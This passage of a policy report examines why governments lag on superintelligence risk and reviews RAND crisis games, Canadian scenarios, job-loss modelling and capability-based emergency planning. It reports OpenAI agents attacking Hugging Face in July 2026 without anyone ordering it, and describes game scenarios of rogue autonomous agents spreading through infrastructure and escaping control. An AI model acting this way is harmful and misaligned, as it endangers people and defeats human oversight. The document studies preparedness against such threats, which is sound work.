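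The absence of visible harm probably mattered more. Amodei writes that, until recently, anyone who judged AI by what it could do then saw something like the latest consumer app. The summer of 2026 allows a partial test of this explanation, because the harm became visible within a few weeks. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and other developers disclosed similar incidents, members of a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. By September, legislators in the United States and Britain were proposing to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the bills to growing fears that AI systems could escape human control.

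The timing fits, but an American election was approaching and ControlAI's campaign was already growing, so the incidents can't be the only cause. The practitioners' survey can't measure the incidents' effect because it closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If politicians respond mainly to visible harm, they are less likely to prepare for dangers that give no early warning. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, and the same share were sceptical.

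Rivalry with China is a powerful argument in Washington. The January analysis found that both parties raised it constantly, and that the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to care only about that rivalry. Politicians who expect AGI and fear that China will build it first have a reason to oppose limits on American companies. Of the practitioners, 54 percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the two countries.

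But rivalry doesn't have to lead to that conclusion. Most of the same practitioners supported arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and Tokuda's question shows why a rival's mistakes could be as dangerous as its success. Rivalry also can't explain the missing emergency plans, because a country that intends to win a race to superintelligence still needs to know what to do if its own systems escape, arguably sooner than a country that isn't racing.

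Companies also spend heavily to influence policy. García Martínez cites figures showing that Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two political funds before the midterms. In 2025, a group funded by Meta planned to spend at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium on state AI laws.

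These figures are a poor measure of lobbying effort, and they don't measure its results. Amazon accounts for 126 of the lobbyists but has many interests besides AI, while OpenAI had only 18. Transformer's election analysis found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in November and pro-safety groups did well. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic supported disclosure laws in three states and now wants the government to be able to block unsafe models. Lobbying may still quietly keep bills from reaching a vote, but the public evidence can't show how often that happens.

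To explain the gap between concern and policy, officials themselves stress a shortage of technical staff. In the open answers to the survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found broad agreement that the US government lacks the expertise to check what companies tell it. One respondent described a dependence on industry voices with "no independent capacity for evaluation". Several worried that companies could use this dependence to shape policy in their own interest. British MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Three of the members of Congress whom the January analysis rated strongest on AI safety had technical backgrounds: a physicist, a computer science graduate and a part-time student of machine learning. Three people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if understanding the technology makes its risks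 easier to take seriously.

Expert staff alone are not enough, though. Britain's AI Security Institute gives ministers technical advice that most governments lack, but ministers have still rejected a moratorium. Experts can tell a government what a model can do, but the government still has to decide how much risk to accept.

The explanation differs by group. Ordinary legislators' silence is best explained by their unfamiliarity with the issue and by harm they cannot see. Rivalry explains why many Americans who do expect AGI oppose limits, and voters apply so little pressure that few politicians suffer politically for doing nothing. British ministers know about the risk and have experts to consult, so their position looks more like a deliberate choice, whether right or wrong.

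### The case that governments are right to hold back

All of these explanations assume that concern ought to have produced more policy. Several critics disagree, for quite different reasons.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer at University College Cork, thinks superintelligence already gets too much attention. Some of the loudest warnings come from people like Altman and Elon Musk, who are racing to build the technology. In O'Sullivan's view, the warnings make these men look like humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge amounts of capital, little regulation and the power to decide for everyone else. Meanwhile, software dictates the movements of warehouse workers, and automated weapons help choose targets in real wars. O'Sullivan argues that governments have followed the companies' lead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strongest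 obligations on the largest models and future ones, and Britain set up a taskforce for extreme and hypothetical risks, while protections for workers remained inadequate.

This is a serious objection, because governments have limited time and existing problems have a strong claim on it. Unlike the theory of neglect, it also explains why heads of government have been so willing to meet the companies' chief executives.

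But who benefits from the warnings does not determine whether they are true, and the incidents of July were real. The two concerns also need not compete. In September 2026, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill because existing law could not deal with threats to people's rights, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). In the same month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence. A regulator that can demand records and inspect models would help with both.

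Anton Leicht accepts that superintelligence may come and that policy could decide how well it goes, but argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that it is too early to write that policy. Nobody knows what the systems will look like, what they will endanger or what governments will be capable of by then, so detailed proposals now are likely to address the wrong problems. They will also be politically hopeless until human-level AI has spread widely enough for voters to notice. Leicht expects some years between that moment and superintelligence, and thinks the important decisions should be made in those years.

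He worries that governments will reach that period unable to make decisions. Mass unemployment could lead to badly designed laws passed in anger, while countries without access to advanced AI might consider attacking those that have it. He therefore advises protecting the ability to make good policy by preparing for job losses, sharing access to AI more widely and making sure that governments understand the technology.

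The change in Amodei's position gives this view some support. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Laws written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic pressed for disclosure first. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory testing, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He has a commercial interest in which rules pass, but his reasoning is sound, because uncertainty about the form of a risk is a good reason to postpone detailed rules until more evidence accumulates.

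Leicht's argument depends on having those years. He says it does not apply if AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence, which the models of AI-driven research can't rule out. The practitioners' median estimate for the time between AGI and superintelligence was five years. A government that started writing laws and hiring testers only when AGI arrived could use most of that time preparing.

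The economist Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, is less worried than either of them. "I don't think it's going to kill us," he told the House roundtable. But he also said the government should seriously fund AI safety research, because people need to know much more about how the models work.

Together, these arguments make a good case against treating every missing law as a failure. Reasonable people can oppose a ban on superintelligence, and ministers who have heard the evidence are entitled to reject one. But the arguments are a much weaker excuse for governments that cannot test a model themselves or have no plan for an emergency. Leicht calls for more government capacity of this kind, and O'Sullivan's complaint that companies have made themselves indispensable is a reason for governments to depend on them less.

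### How far the gap narrowed in 2026

Politicians talked about superintelligence more in 2026 than before. In Britain, the House of Lords held two debates in January. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had prompted the first by warning of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, according to a Lords Library briefing. ControlAI says its work led to both debates, so they are not entirely independent evidence of rising interest.

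The demands also became stronger. ControlAI's statement asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the September letter asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. In October the Welsh MP Ben Lake took up the call for restrictions and an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). In mid-November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a debate on the subject as the first in the Commons.

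The British government's position seems to have moved a little. In January it was still questioning whether superintelligence was possible. By October it wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*), which is a more practical disagreement. Britain changed prime minister in between, which may explain some of the shift.

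ControlAI has also expanded, and by March it had briefed 279 legislators in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. It says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. By early December, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law.

It is harder to say whether the gap narrowed, because it can grow even while politicians do more. If the July incidents alarmed voters and officials faster than governments responded, the gap widened. The available figures don't show whether this happened, because the practitioners' survey and the January analysis of Congress were each done only once, and the polls used different questions. There is good evidence that legislators are paying more attention, but much weaker evidence that governments are better prepared. As recently as July, the practitioners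 said the American government could not independently test the systems it was buying.

Repeating these measurements would help. The analysis of Congress cost only a few hundred dollars, so someone could run it again when the new members take their seats in January 2027, using the same instructions and a human check on the scores. Another survey of practitioners would cost more, but it could show how much the July incidents changed their minds. Each department could also report which plans it has written and rehearsed since the last survey.

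## Crisis games: how officials respond to simulated AI emergencies

A government can test its emergency plans in an afternoon by giving officials an invented crisis and watching what they do. RAND, an American research organisation that has designed wargames since the 1950s, now runs such exercises for advanced AI. Its researchers had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. In several scenarios, the players could not judge what an AI system had done, or could do, without help from the companies that build such systems.

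### How a "Day After AGI" game works

RAND's researchers expect the US government to make much of its AI policy in response to crises, because nobody can predict the effects of AGI well enough to legislate for them all in advance. So they want to know what officials in a crisis would wish they had prepared. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe the crisis-game method in detail in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

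Ten to 16 players meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Adviser. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate anyone who has held the post. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise has much the same politics and technical weaknesses as today's.

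In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss their objectives and agree on advice for the President. In the second, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the players review their earlier advice. Some sessions end with "backcasting", in which players work out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis.

Notetakers record the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the playbooks they wanted (written plans for who does what). RAND analysts then compare notes from several runs of the same scenario. Their published lists include capabilities that the discussion only implied, so the lists are partly the analysts' interpretation.

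Because the games take two hours rather than two days, former deputy secretaries are more willing to take part, and RAND can repeat a scenario with different people. But two hours is hardly enough for a group to work through a difficult option, so the games are more useful for finding problems than for solving them.

### Robot Insurgency: the first turn

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The sessions ranged from one with a single player who had government experience to one made up entirely of current and former officials.

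The game opens after a cyberattack on machines connected to computer networks, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is behind it. In all four runs, players argued about who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

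| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Part China would play |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move forces to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close partner |

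These responses exclude each other. A president who has just mobilised forces against China cannot easily ask Beijing for rapid help with its networks. If the real culprit were an AI agent, blaming China would also give the agent time to spread.

Players also worried about further attacks, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. The reaction is understandable, but it means officials may act most forcefully when they know little about whom they are fighting.

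Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, which slightly understates the risks. Disconnecting a data centre is easier to reverse than going to war, but it could also cut off a hospital that depends on it, and the players admitted that they had no estimates of such side effects.

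### Why attribution is harder with AI agents

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack. Smith and colleagues' players wanted to know where an AI agent came from, who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody at the company had told them to attack. If a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, investigators could identify the model without knowing who was running it, so traces of a Chinese model in an American power station would not prove that China had attacked it.

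The July attack also suggests that answers are likely to come from the developer of the AI involved. The public learned whose models were responsible only when OpenAI announced it. A foreign developer, or one that feared prosecution, might have said nothing. In the game, the government takes about a week to establish that AI agents are responsible, which may be optimistic if the agents' developer does not come forward.

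Players in every run therefore wanted a government team that could quickly analyse AI-enabled attacks. They were unsure how to set one up, because most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies and the evidence is on privately owned networks. One option was a standing partnership with the companies, but the government would then be relying on firms that might be responsible for the attack. Officials would need at least a few investigators of their own to check the companies' account.

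Exercises may also affect whom officials suspect first. In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives took part in a China–Taiwan war game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Rehearsing for such attacks is reasonable, but legislators who rehearse only for attacks by China may be slow to consider that an AI system could have carried out a real attack without human orders.

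### Robot Insurgency: the second turn

A week later in the game, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in every run wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks that officials would need to coordinate any response. All four groups wanted international cooperation that included China, and thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before such a crisis began.

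Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. They never settled the matter, though they agreed the government would need a clear message either way.

Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage. They concluded this mostly because RAND's scenario has the agents already spread everywhere, so it is weak evidence of how a real outbreak would go. The players' discoveries about their own government are more informative.

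The players wanted to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything, but they did not know which machines were most vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or whom to call. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors to identify infrastructure to protect, but it was not detailed enough for them to decide what to unplug first. In their view, the United States had not done the thinking needed to write a plan or built the capabilities to carry one out.

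Much of the difficulty is that private companies make and run most of these machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off-switches into robots and vehicles, since a compromised machine might ignore a command sent over a network. Groups that considered this raised concerns about security and civil rights. Those concerns are reasonable, because an attacker or an abusive government could try to use the same switches.

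However, some of the missing work is cheap. A department could list the most important systems in its field, noting who owns each one, who can switch it off, and what else would stop working if it were switched off. The list would require no new technology and would be just as useful in an ordinary cyberattack.

### Judging other people's claims about AI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which no attack has occurred. Players first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

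Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about what AGI was and whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Players often suggested more investment and looser energy regulation for AI companies, and some proposed giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

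The American company in this scenario wants public money, so it has a reason to declare success. Unless officials have agreed beforehand on what counts as AGI and how to test for it, they will have to define it during the crisis, with the company's own definition in front of them. Governments can do much of this work now, for example by deciding which tests a company must pass, and who will run them, before its request for emergency support is considered.

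European officials faced a similar problem in games that RAND Europe developed with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions held with officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer.

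The players were reluctant to act because restricting FlowGPT would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national champion. They also had no reliable way to test the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Britain, France and other countries that want their own AI champion could easily end up in this position. Players saw that public money could also help, if the government required information about the model as a condition of funding or buying it.

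In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights. Players lost the leverage they had in the first turn, when they could at least pressure one company. Only measures that did not depend on any developer, such as strengthening hospitals' and power companies' defences, remained useful.

The European players also lost time discussing what they were facing, because they had no agreed point at which a rise in AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. A government can set such a threshold in advance with very little effort, for instance by deciding that attacks on a certain number of hospitals within a week trigger a cabinet meeting. This would sometimes lead to an unnecessary meeting, but that would do little harm.

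### An AI-designed virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten games with 119 participants. The scenario begins when a virus that someone has created with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups are trying to obtain similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI merely makes biological weapons easier to build or changes the threat altogether, and about whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. They also disagreed about how much scientific and commercial progress to sacrifice for security. But they identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need.

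That priority is sensible because it does not depend on settling how much AI adds to the threat. A system that detects an unusual virus early is useful whether the virus came from an AI-assisted laboratory, an ordinary laboratory or an animal. The case for restricting models depends much more on knowing AI's contribution, and nobody can withdraw a model's weights once a developer has published them.

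The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, ran a related scenario with senior leaders from several countries at the Munich Security Conference in 2025. NTI (2025) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, lacks the capabilities and agility to deal with AI. If so, governments cannot rely on the treaty for the warning that RAND's players wanted and will have to build surveillance systems themselves.

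### The Canadian workshop and games about AI races

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, considered what the world might look like in 2030 instead of managing a simulated emergency. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* sets out five scenarios based on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

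| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as now, and easier to control | Criminals and terrorists misuse it |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
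| Rogue ASI | At least one superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction or permanent loss of power |

In two of the five scenarios, superintelligence is dangerous even though it is controllable and works as its owner intended. A government that prepared only for loss of control would be unprepared for both.

The Canadian recommendations also go further than RAND's. They include preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable, and creating checks to stop a chief executive or political leader from using AI to seize power. Countries without leading AI companies could begin work on agreements for the United States and China to join later.

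The format probably explains much of the difference. RAND's players arrive after something has gone wrong, so they ask for ways to respond, while people who spend a day thinking about 2030 still have time to prevent things. Neither set of recommendations shows which approach works better, and a government that held only emergency exercises would probably hear too little about prevention. It is unclear how many of the Canadian participants supported each recommendation. They received the scenarios in a background paper before the meeting. Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew on other literature as well as the discussion, and they note that the final text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views.

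Cooperation usually fares badly in games about AI races. When teams play competing firms and states, the firms generally start to race, cyber-espionage becomes widespread, and several teams often reach transformative AI at about the same time. People playing a game about a race may behave more competitively than real governments would, but the frequent ties are still a reason to doubt plans that assume a single clear winner.

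### What players asked for across the scenarios

| Game | What players most wanted |
|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Rapid analysis of AI agents and cyberattacks, targeted shutdowns, backup systems, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | Ways to check claims about AI, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | Biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of who is acquiring weapons, better intelligence |
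| European cyber games | Agreed crisis thresholds, independent testing of models, reviews of cyberdefences, information from developers |
| Canadian workshop | International cooperation, limits on the most dangerous AI, checks on concentrated power |

The need for independent technical expertise came up in games about three quite different emergencies: a cyberattack by AI agents, a company's claim to have built AGI, and criminal misuse of a state-backed model. Building this expertise is one of the safer investments because a government can do it without knowing which emergency is coming. Practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology, who did not play a game, also identified the lack of such expertise as a weakness. The need for contacts with AI companies and foreign governments recurred in the games too. Governments have to establish these contacts before a crisis, since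 players found that doing so took too long once one had begun.

Repeated findings across these games are weaker evidence than they seem. RAND designed or helped design most of the games, and the same few researchers wrote several of the reports. Ten runs of one scenario also share that scenario's assumptions.

### Job loss, safety nets and public trust

None of these preparations would help much if AI put millions of people out of work. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games on economic disruption and on the role of business and civil society. Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Shenk and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace every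 tool the government now has, and they describe a period in which public institutions might lose legitimacy while the economy becomes unstable.

The games cannot show how likely that is, but an economic model gives some idea of the range of possible outcomes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. The median American adult in the paper's survey expected an outcome between these two, with cognitive employment 4 percent lower by 2030.

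Job losses on the extreme path would hurt the government's budget as well as workers. Taxes on labour provide two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026). On Korinek and colleagues' extreme path, labour's share of national income falls by a quarter, from 60 to 45 percent. If the economy stayed the same size and taxes on labour fell in proportion, the government would lose about a sixth of its total revenue just as more people needed help.

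However, the economy would grow. If it grew by a third, 45 percent of the new total would equal 60 percent of the old one, and revenue from labour taxes would recover. At 15 percent growth a year, this would take a little over two years. This is a rough calculation, and growth might arrive well after the job losses. But it suggests that the worst problem could be a gap of several years, when people have lost their wages and the government has not yet collected much tax on the new wealth. Governments would then need the ability to pay benefits quickly to a very large number of people as urgently as they need a new tax base.

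Brookings (2026), an American think tank, described the many recent US proposals for closing the gap as "a soup, not a plan". It groups them into categories including "brakes", which slow automation to buy time, "steers", which influence the choices of employers and workers, and "buffers", which strengthen the safety net. *Economic Policy for AGI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares 24 measures and favours a phased approach based on a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level. A phased approach suits the uncertainty because a government could build the payment system now and raise the amounts only if jobs disappear. The comparison used an automated method, so officials should check its ranking against the results of real benefit programmes.

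RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) also examines what organisations outside government could do, drawing on interviews, published research and observations from five exercises. It suggests that employers, unions, charities and professional bodies plan for workers to change jobs, pay for retraining and give people credible information about AI. Trusted local organisations may well be better than ministers at explaining a crisis. Retraining is less promising as a voluntary measure, because a company that saves money by replacing its staff has little reason to retrain them, and nobody knows which jobs will last.

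### What a game can and cannot show

Games are most reliable at showing that a plan is missing. If experienced officials don't know who can order a shutdown, that is a problem however unlikely the game's scenario is. A plan may exist that the players have never heard of, perhaps because it is classified or belongs to another department, but it would be little use in the first few hours if the people who had to carry it out didn't know about it.

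Players cannot learn from a game how likely its scenario is. RAND made AI agents the culprits in Robot Insurgency because the danger could be very large, not because it had calculated that such an attack was probable.

Games also cannot predict what real leaders would do. Players know that nobody has died and that their careers are safe, and they have no secret intelligence, angry voters or president to deal with. Two-thirds of the Robot Insurgency players were analysts. Players who recommend cooperation with China in a conference room might not do so after a real attack on Los Angeles.

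Some findings follow directly from the design of the games. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, players were not told who the attacker was, so they wanted to know. The European scenario included a developer that the government could not check, so players asked for independent testing. Players also raised less predictable problems. For example, the favoured responses to different attackers were incompatible, and players could not name the systems to disconnect first.

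### Have disaster rehearsals misled cyber policy?

Sean Lawson, who writes about cybersecurity policy, is a sharp critic of these exercises. His *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responded in October 2026 to a report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophic cyberattack and hurrying to educate members of Congress about it. Lawson argues that Washington has repeated the same pattern for thirty years, in which organisers treat disaster as inevitable and assume that the public will panic, and the news media then report the exercise itself as evidence of the threat. He regards such scenarios as marketing that uses fear to win policies that benefit the organisers, and he argues that it often backfires.

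RAND is part of the history Lawson describes. It named its exercise method after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In 1996, it published an exercise in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later, with America at war with Iran, Lawson observes that cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. In two of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, players chose to discuss how to stop the public from panicking, which also fits Lawson's description.

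Lawson is right that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is, and that companies rehearsing in front of legislators have something to sell. RAND does not sell AI models, but the donors behind Robot Insurgency included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings, and it paid for the report on the 26 economic and civil society games itself.

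The Iranian example is less conclusive than it appears. Iran's attacks may have been weak because the danger was always exaggerated, or because thirty years of warnings led to better defences. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with deterrence, which leaves no evidence when it works because nothing happens. But this does not show that the old exercises were right, since anyone could use the same argument to defend a prediction of disaster that did not come true.

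The better answer to Lawson is that a rehearsal can be useful even if its scenario never happens. Girven says RAND's aim is "not prediction but preparedness". A list of who can switch off which system helps against Chinese hackers, criminals and faulty software as well as rogue AI. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that government agencies need realistic exercises as well as written plans, to expose weaknesses that checklists miss. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that political scientists have been making wargaming more systematic. His criticism therefore applies mainly to exercises meant to show that a disaster is coming, and much less to those that test whether a government could cope with one.

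The July attack on Hugging Face, which came after RAND wrote Robot Insurgency, was much smaller than the scenario in the game, but it makes the game's basic premise harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

Governments can reduce the risk that Lawson describes by changing how they run exercises. The second turn of a RAND game usually makes the crisis worse, which teaches players that more drastic action would have been wise. Some games should end with a false alarm or a minor fault, so that players also see the harm overreacting can do. Organisers should publish who funded the game and who took part, and officials should be wary when the recommended remedy is the organiser's own product.

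RAND also plans to run Robot Insurgency again, this time giving players some of the capabilities that earlier groups wanted, such as rapid attribution. If those players still cannot agree on a response, slow attribution was not the main obstacle. RAND may also give players a finished playbook to criticise. A government could run the game with its own plan, the officials who would have to carry it out and the telephone numbers they would have to call.

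## Capability assessments: what governments could do in an emergency

Most governments decide which emergencies to plan for by ranking risks. They estimate how likely each disaster is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for the ones at the top. Capability-based planning starts instead with the things a government might have to do, such as tracing an attack or cutting off a data centre. Planners give priority to the actions that would help in many possible futures, without first deciding which future is most likely. Britain's experience of Covid-19 is a warning about relying on ranking alone.

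### How Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British officials considered pandemic influenza the country's most serious civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his civil servants put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. They estimated that one could kill 750,000 people in a reasonable worst case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes how this scenario came to dominate planning.

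The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024) concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". By 2019 the country's national risk assessment had two worst cases for human infectious disease: a flu pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and a new disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, that killed 200. It did not include a disease other than flu that could spread through the whole population, although SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had made one foreseeable. Officials also treated a pandemic's deaths as more or less inevitable, so they gave little thought to the testing, tracing and isolation that might prevent them.

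Influenza deserved its high rank and remains the greatest pandemic risk. The mistake was to assume that preparing for the top-ranked scenario would cover the others. Nobody properly checked that the preparations existed, either. According to successive risk assessments, the health department had a national plan for SARS, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and doubts that it ever existed.

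Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil contingencies team before the pandemic, testified that her staff did not have the capacity to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Limited capacity is a fair objection to writing a separate plan for every threat, but a weaker one to capability-based planning, because a contact-tracing service works against many diseases and a government has to build it only once.

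Britain's current system for assessing risks is poorly suited to AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and any with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) gives a slightly longer horizon of two to five years. The likelihood threshold should not exclude AI, because AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment is about 1 in 2,000 a year, 50 times the threshold. The time horizon is a bigger obstacle, since many experts expect the most dangerous systems to arrive after it ends.

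The British government also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure on the country, rather than an acute one that could suddenly become an emergency. It is reviewing its methods and intends to change them from 2027, possibly by using several scenarios for each risk. This would fix the error that the pandemic exposed, but only for risks that officials include in the assessment.

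### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues, a team of five at the AI governance programme of the non-profit Arcadia Impact, published their alternative in August 2026. It begins with a library of scenarios. American planners once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, and because 12 of these involved terrorism, the list leaned towards it. To limit this bias, Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios by a stated rule.

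The scenarios fall into four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. Within each class, three two-way questions distinguish the scenarios. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Questions for the other classes include whether anyone intended the harm and whether a person approved the decisive action. Three two-way questions have eight combinations of answers, so the whole library should have eight scenarios per class, or 32 in total. The pilot library had 28 or 29. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team picked a more severe one.

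A capability is an action paired with a target, such as "contain" with "compute". The team listed 65 capabilities, and raters judge each one in each scenario on five criteria.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for the capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
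| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 negligible, 2 partial, 3 major |
| Externalities (X) | How much harm would using it cause? | 1 low, 2 significant, 3 severe |

Externalities are "low" if they are limited to money and effort, and "severe" if they include harm that lasts for years after the measure ends or that falls on people who faced little of the original risk. Each scenario also has a severity score, S, which is 1 for a national disaster, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

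The last step is to choose a decision rule, which turns the ratings into priorities. Two of the rules count scenarios as follows:

no-regret score = number of scenarios in which A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

insurance score = number of scenarios in which N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2

The no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many situations without doing severe harm. The insurance rule favours those that nothing else can replace in a global catastrophe or worse. An invented example with three capabilities and four scenarios shows how much the two rules' results can differ. Each cell gives effectiveness, externalities and whether the capability is necessary, and a dash means "not applicable".

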